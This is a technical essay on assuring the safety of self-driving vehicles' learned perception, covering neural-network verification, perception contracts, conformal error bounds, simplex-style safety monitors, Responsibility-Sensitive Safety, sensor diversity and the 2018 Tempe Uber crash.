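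An authority can also keep its test signs secret or generate them at random on the day. With random signs, the authority can publish the rules for generating them, so developers know what to prepare for but not which cases they will get. If a car stops at all 100 randomly generated signs, the tester can also be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 3% of signs generated in the same way. Secret signs become less useful with repeated testing, because a developer who fails, repairs the car and returns learns something about them each time.

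Neither method covers an attacker, who searches for a pattern that works instead of choosing stickers at random. A tester has to search at least as hard as the attacker to find out whether such a pattern exists. Even if the tester finds nothing, a better search may succeed.

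## What can be proved about a perception network?

A proof covers every change of a given kind to the network's input, including any that a search for harmful stickers would miss. Researchers can now produce such proofs for fairly small networks. They can also prove that a whole vehicle stays safe as long as its perception errors stay within a stated limit.

Local robustness is the property researchers most often prove about a network on its own. A network f is locally robust at an image x, for a tolerance ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those in x by at most ε. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so a tolerance of 2/255 lets each one move up or down by up to two steps.

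### How the proofs work

The simple classifier adds up 3,072 numbers with weights of +1 or −1, so changing each number by at most ε can lower the total by at most 3,072ε. This proves that if an image's total exceeds the threshold for "stop sign" by more than 3,072ε, no such change can stop the classifier from labeling it a stop sign.

Real networks are harder to check because their neurons switch on and off. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum, passes it on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Over the permitted range of images, some neurons are always on, some are always off, and the rest could be either. An exact solver has to cover both options for each undecided neuron. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to weighted sums like the one above, which are easy to check. But 100 undecided neurons have about 10^30 combinations. Solvers can rule out many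 of these at once, but exact methods alone are still practical only for small networks.

Bound propagation takes less computation. It works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range that must contain each neuron's output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the network is robust at that image. However, the ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. The extra width grows from layer to layer, so the method can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Better versions express each bound in terms of the inputs, which lets the two outputs cancel. The leading tools also split undecided neurons into their on and off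 cases and calculate new bounds for each.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about a modified classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and outputs the most common label. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't alter the vote much. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes (more than half), no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

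This method works for networks of any size because it doesn't require looking inside them. However, testers have to estimate p by sampling, so the result holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and each image takes thousands of runs. The limit is also small. It applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing every value by one brightness step already gives a total change of 1.5. A sticker that turns 2% of the image from black to white gives a change of about 55.

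### What the tools can handle

An annual competition measures progress in verifying neural networks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant.

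Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The penalty is steep because verification tools can have bugs, and a certifier who accepts a proof relies on the tool that produced it. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on details of the computer.

One set of problems uses networks trained to be provably robust. A network's certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that it labels correctly and on which α,β-CROWN can prove it robust within 1,000 seconds. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images of 200 kinds.

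| Images and tolerance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

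Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the networks trained for a tolerance of 8/255 label about 57% correctly. The wide network at 2/255 looks less robust than the standard one, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the wide network's images, so it may be just as robust but harder to check.

The competition also includes much larger networks. One has 138 million weights, and its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values. Three classifiers for German road signs have between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1, and their problems set tolerances from 1 to 15 brightness steps. A problem can be included even if no tool can solve it, so these entries show what developers are attempting. Another set of problems replaces arbitrary pixel changes with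 camera movements, which are closer to what a vehicle experiences but tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

### Certificates against patches

A sticker makes a large change in one place, so proving that a network is robust to it takes a different kind of proof. In 2022, Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published PatchCleanser, a defence against such patches. It covers part of the image with a blank square before classifying it, and repeats this with the square in enough positions that any patch up to a stated size is completely hidden in at least one of them.

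If the network gives the same label for every position, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each image whose label differs from the majority and adds a second square, again trying every position. It outputs a minority label only if that label stays the same for every position of the second square, and otherwise it outputs the majority label. If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of squares, a wrong label caused by the patch cannot pass this test, because one of the second squares hides the patch. No single patch of the stated size can then change the output.

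On ImageNet, a standard collection of images with 1,000 kinds of object, the defence labelled 83.9% of clean images correctly. It guaranteed the right label for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, so about a quarter of the images it got right had no guarantee. The defence has to run the network dozens of times for each image. The guarantee holds only if the attacker keeps to the stated size and number of patches, whereas Eykholt's team spread several stickers across the sign.

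### Robust but wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby object that a certifier needs accurate perception, not robustness. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust, and a detector that misses every red car may be too.

Certified accuracy partly answers this objection because it counts only correct labels. But the proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around the test images. A photograph of a new junction differs from every test photograph by far more than eight brightness steps, so none of the proofs applies to it. The certifier has to go back to statistics to say anything about new junctions.

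Their other objection, in 2024, was that guarantees had scaled only to relatively simple systems and not to a car's object detector. The 2026 competition suggests that this is still true. Its version of the YOLO detector replaces the main part with a much smaller network and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property is also weak, because it requires only that at least one box still report the object with enough confidence, and it allows extra boxes around objects that aren't there. An entry from Collins Aerospace has inputs of realistic size, with 1.2 million values per image, but its network has only 1.8 million weights.

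A network is easier to prove correct when its inputs have a clear meaning. The competition's ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, using five numbers that describe the situation, so engineers can state directly what the advice should be. Some researchers try to get the same advantage for images. They train one network to draw the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second to estimate that distance from the picture. Together they form a single network whose five inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool can then prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance, but only for pictures that the first network can draw.

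### Proving that the car stops anyway

A car doesn't need perfect perception if the rest of the system can tolerate the errors. A perception contract states how large the errors may be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a list M(x) of the readings that perception might produce when the true state of the car and its surroundings is x. The contract must meet two conditions:

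- Conformance: in every environment e that the contract covers, the actual reading h(x, e) is on the list M(x).
- Correctness: if the car is in a safe set of states R, and the controller acts on any reading from the list, the car is still in R at the next step.

Correctness involves only the controller and the car's physics, so engineers can prove it by conventional methods. Conformance depends on the network, and developers generally have to check it against data.

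Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. It can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. It measures the distance to the lorry ten times a second and moves 2 metres between readings. Under the contract, the perceived distance never exceeds the true distance by more than 5 metres. The controller brakes fully as soon as a reading is 32 metres or less, and keeps braking.

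If a reading is above 32 metres, the true distance is above 27. By the next reading the car has moved 2 metres, so the true distance is still above 25. If that reading triggers the brakes, the car has room to stop. If it doesn't, the reading was again above 32 metres, and the same argument applies to the next one. The car therefore always stops in time if it starts far enough away. If the controller waited for a reading of 30 metres, the car might begin braking with only 23 metres left and hit the lorry at about 20 km/h.

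Reachability analysis does the same for more complicated systems. A computer starts with all the states the vehicle might be in, allows for every error the contract permits, and calculates all the states that could follow. It repeats this step by step and checks that none of these states is a collision.

The braking proof doesn't depend on how the network works, only on its error staying within 5 metres. If the network misses the lorry completely, the contract is broken and the proof no longer applies. This kind of contract doesn't suit road signs well, because misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign is an error that can't be measured in metres. A contract for signs could limit how many readings in a row may be wrong, but someone would still have to show that stickers on a sign can't cause more wrong readings than the limit allows.

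### Getting the limit from data

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set an error limit, such as 5 metres. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains the standard method. The tester measures N errors, sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit, where α is the acceptable chance that a new error exceeds it. With 99 errors and α = 5%, this is the 95th error. A new error from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th.

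The method requires no knowledge of the network and no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it does require enough data. Keeping the chance of exceeding the limit to 5% takes at least 19 cases, and keeping it to one in a billion takes almost a billion. The need for so much data also makes test driving impractical.

The guarantee also applies to cases as a whole, so it can be valid even if the limit is consistently wrong for one kind of case. If 4% of the vehicles ahead are red, the limit could be wrong for every red vehicle and still hold 96% of the time.

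The new case must also be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Fog breaks this condition if the tester collected the data in clear weather. An attacker's sticker also breaks it, because the attacker picks the case instead of drawing it at random. Consecutive frames of one drive are not exchangeable either, so testers often treat a whole drive as one case and record its largest error.

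A single limit for a whole drive can be too cautious because, as Geng and colleagues observed, perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is. They divided the possible positions into regions, gave each region its own limit and split the 5% chance of failure among the regions. They used a search algorithm to choose region boundaries that would keep the limits tight where this mattered most for the reachability analysis.

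They tried this on a toy car that climbs a hill, with a network estimating its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the calculated sets of possible states were 21% smaller in total than with the best earlier method, which varies the limit over time. The calculation took 256 hours instead of about 48. They also tried it on a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers round a corner using lidar. The total area of the sets barely changed, from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, though the proven distance from the nearest wall grew from 20 to 21 centimetres.

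The racing car's proof covers 50 steps at ten steps per second, or five seconds of driving, and took 212.5 hours of computing. It guarantees a 95% chance that the car stays within the proven region on each run. A taxi that made such a turn 100 times a day could leave that region five times a day and still meet the guarantee.

### When conditions change

A proof that holds in one environment may not hold in another. The method of Peper and colleagues weakens the safety claim when the environment changes. It gives results of the form "with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β", where β comes from the original environment and γ from data on the new one.

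In a simulated route-following task, the proof guaranteed that the agent would succeed at least 58% of the time. The agent succeeded in every trial in the original environment, so the guarantee was very conservative. Four new sets of data from that environment gave a confidence of 65% to 78% that the proof still applied. Biasing the agent's readings in ten different ways cut its success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence fell to zero each time.

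The method clearly recognised these large changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones because they could not say whether the proof should still apply. The confidence figures are also medians over all the states, so half the states had a confidence no higher than the figure reported. Their theorem covers only the most conservative way of combining the states' confidence values. In one result, the hill-climbing car had a 99.91% chance of reaching the goal, but it started at top speed about four steps away.

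Miao and colleagues use a contract to correct perception while the car is driving. They run it backwards, from a reading to all the true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. In the braking example, a reading of 32 metres could mean a true distance of as little as 27 metres, so the controller would act as if the lorry were 27 metres away.

They tested this in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, using two standard networks, YOLOv8n and LaneNet. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened those drives by an average of only 2.8%.

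Miao and colleagues proved that the corrected car is always safe if the contract holds, so the contract must have been broken in the 12 remaining failures. They had used another neural network to learn which true states could lie behind each reading. On new data, the network's answers included the true state only 91.2% of the time, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car is safe, although the correction made it much safer in bad weather.

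### Is complete verification impossible in principle?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limits of verification are fundamental, not merely practical. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, so a million random digits almost certainly have a much higher complexity than a million zeros. Hasan encodes each decision of an AI system as a string containing the input, the output and the safety policy, and claims that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe decisions whose complexity exceeds a certain level.

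The proof adapts a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a verifier could prove, for some very large n, that "x is safe and has complexity above n". A program could then search through all possible proofs, find the first one of this form and output its x. The program contains little more than a description of the verifier and the number n, so it is much shorter than n digits. x would then have complexity below n, which contradicts the proof.

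This argument is valid, but it shows only that the verifier cannot prove the combined statement. The obstacle is the part about complexity, and the argument would work without any mention of safety. To certify a decision, a verifier has to prove only that it is safe. Suppose the policy is that the last digit of x must be 0. Half of all strings comply, including extremely complex ones, so Hasan's assumption that safe decisions are plentiful holds. A verifier can confirm that any of these strings complies by checking its last digit. The claim about safe decisions therefore does not follow from the theorem.

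Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of safety to each decision. If the claim were true, this would not help, because there would be no proof to attach to a decision that the verifier cannot certify.

Some properties are beyond any fixed verifier, such as whether an arbitrary program with unlimited time and memory will ever stop running. But braking for a lorry is a bounded task, with a finite number of possible readings and a few seconds in which to stop, so a computer can in principle check every case. A simple program can check whether the stopping distance is shorter than the perceived distance, however complex the camera image, but it cannot determine from those two numbers whether the perceived distance is correct.

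## Can a simpler, trusted monitor keep the system safe?

Nobody can fully verify the network that estimates the distance to a lorry, but engineers can verify a short program that brakes when the distance gets too small. The simplex architecture gives a program of this kind authority over a more capable system. Control engineers proposed it in the 1990s so that they could try out new controllers on running equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

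- A high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation, without any guarantee that it is safe.
- A safe controller does much less, often just bringing the system to a halt, but engineers can build and check it by conventional methods.
- A safety monitor watches the state of the system and hands control to the safe controller when the state gets too close to danger.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. The controller can catch a balancing pendulum that has tilted a little, but not one that has nearly fallen over, so the monitor's limit must lie inside the recoverable range. Nesti and colleagues calculated this range for a real pendulum. For a small rover, whose dangers are harder to put into equations, they used a set of simple limits instead. They also ran the monitor and safe controller in an isolated part of the computer, which protects them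 if the software around the network crashes or is hacked.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this pattern because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. The aim is to let the learned controller act only while the conditions for safety hold.

### A drone inside a fence

Aviation has a standard for this method, ASTM F3269. The 2017 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*, covered unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, extended the standard to aircraft in general. The newer edition offers run-time assurance, meaning checks during operation, as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is safe.

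A simple monitor works well for a drone that has to stay inside a block of airspace. Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second. If it banks at 30 degrees, it needs about 71 metres to turn away, which is the radius of its turn. It covers another 20 metres if the monitor takes a second to react, and its satellite navigation may be off by 5 metres. The monitor therefore has to step in at least 96 metres from the boundary, or about 170 metres if a wind of 10 metres per second is blowing the drone outwards.

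In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the conditions that the 2021 revision was to set. The monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the design assurance level that the complex function would have needed, which is level A if a failure of that function could be catastrophic. The designers must also check that, at every point in the intended range of operation, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must build one or forbid the drone to operate there.

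The fallback can be drastic. In a cargo drone project at the German Aerospace Center, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over a town. Ending the flight is acceptable because the route crosses unpopulated land.

A fence also makes software updates easier. One goal of the revision was to let developers change the complex function after certification with as little recertification as possible. Each new version of a network weakens the evidence from test miles but does not change the vehicle's turning circle.

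The fence protects only against the drone leaving its permitted airspace. It does not stop the drone from hitting another aircraft inside that airspace. A guard against collisions would need some way to detect the other aircraft.

### What a car's guard has to detect

Almost every road hazard is of that second kind. Jha and colleagues distinguish independent monitors, which have their own sensing and make little use of the main system's plans, from integrated monitors, which check those plans several steps ahead.

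Automatic emergency braking with plain radar is an independent monitor. It can be simple enough to assure, but its designers have to trade braking too often against braking too late. If the monitor checks for obstacles ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. Requiring several detections in a row removes random false alarms but adds some delay, and it doesn't help with a metal plate on the road, which reflects radar every time.

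Such a guard can also undo a good decision. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car that swings wide to pass a cyclist, and a lane-keeping function then steers it back towards the cyclist. A guard also covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections.

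They also report a more hopeful view, that the monitor may not need to understand how a danger arose. A car can get into trouble in many ways, but in the last second it has only a few possible responses, essentially braking or swerving. But the monitor still has to pick the right response, and a stop sign requires the car to brake even if nothing is in the way.

An integrated monitor needs a description of the surroundings about as good as the main system's. If it uses the main world model, it inherits the main system's mistakes, so it can't check for a pedestrian who is missing from that model. A separate model built with conventional software would probably be less accurate and cause false alarms. (If it were just as accurate, the main system could use it too.) A separate learned model raises the original assurance problem again, and Jha and colleagues expect that a second system would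 get less development and testing than the first.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a precise set of rules for checking a car's actions. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, promotes these rules. A car that follows them should never be at fault for an accident, although other drivers may still hit it.

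For a car following another vehicle, the rules set a minimum distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the car's own speed and u is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The car may take a time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. If both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the car has to stay about 40 metres behind.

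Conventional software can easily check whether a car is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but only against the world model that perception produces. If perception puts a lorry at 45 metres when it is at 30, the car passes the check even though it is too close. If perception misses the lorry altogether, the software has no distance to check.

The 2017 paper treats sensing errors as a separate problem. It estimates that testing the sensing directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. To avoid that much driving, it assumes that errors in different sensors are nearly independent, so developers can test each sensor separately and multiply the error rates.

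Bloomfield and Rushby also criticize two other checks on actions for relying on the main world model. The Safety Force Field tries to keep a car from creating dangerous situations, and REDriver compares a car's planned path with Chinese traffic law.

### Eight ways to place a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures for a system whose perception and choice of actions are both learned. In the table, an action guard is conventional software that checks planned actions against a world model. A backup guard is also conventional software, but it has its own simple sensing and can override everything else.

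| | What is guarded | By what | Can the whole be assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No guard | No |
| 2 | Whole system | Backup guard | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards acceptably |
| 3 | Actions | Action guard using the main world model | No, the model may be wrong |
| 4 | Actions and whole system | Action guard using the main world model, plus backup guard | Yes, through the backup |
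| 5 | Actions | Action guard with its own learned world model | No, either model may be wrong |
| 6 | Actions | Action guard using one world model built by two different perception systems | Weakly |
| 7 | Actions and whole system | Action guard using a world model built by two different perception systems, plus backup guard | Yes, through the backup |
| 8 | Actions and whole system | The guards in 7, but with several specialised backups and an assured detector that picks the right one | Yes, through the backups |

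A simpler, trusted monitor can keep the system safe only in designs that have a backup guard. The other layers reduce how often the backup has to act. Suppose the main system mistakes an obstruction for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. On its own, the backup would detect something solid at the last moment and brake hard. A guard with better perception might detect the obstruction sooner and change lanes.

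Nuclear power stations use layers in the same way. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. Shutting down a reactor is disruptive and expensive, so operators benefit from the limitation system even though the safety claim does not depend on it.

The system's safety depends on how often the backup has to act, unless the backup is perfect. Suppose the main system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and the middle layer catches 99% of these mistakes, so the backup has to act every 10,000 hours. If the backup fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act, there is an accident every 100 million hours. If the middle layer catches only 90%, there is an accident every 10 million hours. A developer who needs the lower accident rate has to justify the 99% figure, which depends on learned perception.

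For a car, the "yes" in the table also depends on the backup covering every serious hazard, which Bloomfield and Rushby say needs careful justification. I don't expect the backup to cover hazards involving signs.

#### Guards for narrow conditions

Specialised guards might cover more conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", narrow sets of conditions that each suit a particular guard. In slow traffic, forward-looking radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, a guard could look further ahead using cameras and image processing without machine learning, then adjust the speed.

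One guard does not suit both low and high speeds, because stopping distance rises steeply with speed. A car at 10 metres per second can stop in about 6 metres if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second it needs 56 metres with the same braking, or 150 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. A guard that reacts to everything 150 metres ahead would react too often to be tolerable in a city, where most of those things are irrelevant to the car.

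A detector then has to identify which conditions apply, and it needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that it might not need machine learning. A map and the car's speed would usually show whether the car is on a motorway. But Waymo's cars were on motorways when they drove into construction zones, so a detector that relied on the map would have selected the ordinary motorway guard.

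### The crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar. Its software combined their outputs using a priority scheme that favoured some sensors over others and recent detections over older ones. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

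| Seconds before impact | Label and sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating (lidar) | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane |
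| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate a speed and usually predicted that the object would stay put. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted a little longer and the object was in a traffic lane, the software predicted that it would follow that lane. It never predicted that the pedestrian would cross, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

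The positions alone would have been more useful than the labels. A person walking at a normal pace covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so a tracker that had kept the past positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. Predictive processing keeps this history in the world model and treats a sudden change of label as a surprise. Uber later changed its software to keep the history. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

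Uber's old software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within the braking limits Uber had set. Those limits allowed a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, built up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Stopping from 44 mph within them takes about 41 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software then held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried about false alarms. When that second was over, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. Uber relied on the human operator to handle emergencies, but she was looking at her phone.

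The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted it with a simple guard, an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

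Those simulations assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at 43 to 44 mph when the system would have braked, right at the 43 mph limit of its pedestrian function. Still, the result is good evidence that a simple monitor can catch a major failure of learned perception. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority, so both systems could run together.

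### Two channels and one hard scene

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects to fusing all the sensors into a single channel, because the sensors then overlap without being independent. It proposes separate channels, such as one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car alone. This is a form of diversity, which means using differently built components in the hope that they will not fail together.

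Shared failures limit how much a second channel can improve safety. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But if one in ten of each channel's failures occurs on a scene that both get wrong, they fail together once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Even if engineers removed every failure that the two channels don't share, the pair would still fail together once in 100,000 demands.

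This can happen without any shared defect. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is hard, and each channel fails on 10% of hard scenes and never on easy ones. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 scenes. Even if the failures are independent within the hard scenes, both channels fail on 1% of those scenes, or again once in 100,000 scenes overall.

The 2017 paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety allows for some dependence between errors. It assumes that joint errors are at most c times as frequent as they would be if the errors were independent, where c is a modest number. In both examples above, c is 1,000.

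Showing that two channels fail independently takes as much testing as measuring how often they fail together. Showing with 95% confidence that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Showing directly that the pair fails less than once in 100 million takes about 300 million. A developer could instead test each channel separately and multiply the two failure rates, but only if the channels fail independently. To check that, the developer has to collect failures of one channel and see whether the other failed too. If the channels are independent, only about one failure in 10,000 will be shared, and confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 failures. At one failure per 10,000 demands, collecting them takes about 300 million demands.

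Without such data, the argument has to rest on physics. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the 2017 paper argues that a camera may miss an object in fog, whereas lidar may detect one that isn't there. That argument is reasonable for the sensors but covers little of the rest of the perception system. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that frozen frames and delays corrupt data before fusion, and that a calibration fault can shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the networks can't be assumed to be independent, even when they use different sources of data, but its experiments did not cover sensors as different as cameras and radar.

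A 2023 accident in San Francisco is an example of a hard scene. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car then dragged the victim for several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, though Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the accident probably contributed.

They ask whether any training set would have included such a scene. If none did, a second network trained on different data would have been no better prepared than the first. A second kind of sensor might not help either, since cameras and lidar mounted high on a car both have a poor view of the ground beneath it. The fallback of pulling over to the side of the road is sensible after most collisions, but not with a person under the car.

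Developers can now add this scene to their tests, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that difficult cases do not seem to thin out as developers work through them. Each remaining case is rarer than the last, but there are so many that together they still matter.

Diversity still helps. In the examples above, two channels fail a tenth as often as one, and Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse systems are generally more reliable. But they object to claiming a particular number for the benefit, and I think the arithmetic supports their objection.

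### Guards that do more than stop

Some recent designs try to make a conventional guard less crude. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a lidar program that detects obstacles from their geometry, without machine learning. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. This guarantee determines how fast the car may go.

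Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is certain to detect an obstacle 70 centimetres high from 50 metres away. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it can stop in time from about 88 km/h. The program is certain to detect an obstacle 30 centimetres high only within 10 metres, which lowers the safe speed to about 33 km/h.

The guard does not need to identify the obstacle, so a label that keeps changing, as it did in Tempe, would not affect it. But it cannot read signs, and it can only respond by stopping the car, sometimes for obstacles that are not in the way.

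*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two-way communication between the guard and the main system. When the guard finds an obstacle that the main system has missed, it can send the position to the main system and request a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The guard also uses the main system's learned lane detection, so that it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

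The team tested the lane information in the CARLA simulator, running each setup ten times. They made the main system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, only the unguarded car crashed, and it did so in every run. With the obstacle in the next lane, no car crashed, but the older guard stopped the car unnecessarily in nine of the ten runs. With lane information, the car finished the route in seven runs instead of one, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unguarded car.

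The requests for a new plan were tested separately, in another simulator, because the driving network in CARLA could not accept them. In the second simulator, the car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment has combined the two directions in one system.

Letting the monitor use learned information breaks the usual rule for such designs. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's output. The proof is sound, but it covers only cases in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a dirty lens could make both fail at once, even if neither uses the other's output.

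The paper gives formulas for the risk of an accident when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error also misleads the new guard. The risk is f₁ with the older guard, f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one, and f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with none. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are 20%, 90% and 50%, the three risks are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues call the increase over the older guard marginal, but if lane errors always mislead the new guard (f₃ = 1), it is no safer in these cases than having no guard.

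Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still holds for vehicles moving away from the car, because they leave the car more room to stop. It may therefore suit motorways with separated traffic, but it does not cover a person walking across the road, as the pedestrian in Tempe was.

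## Can the system notice that it is misreading the scene, and who takes over?

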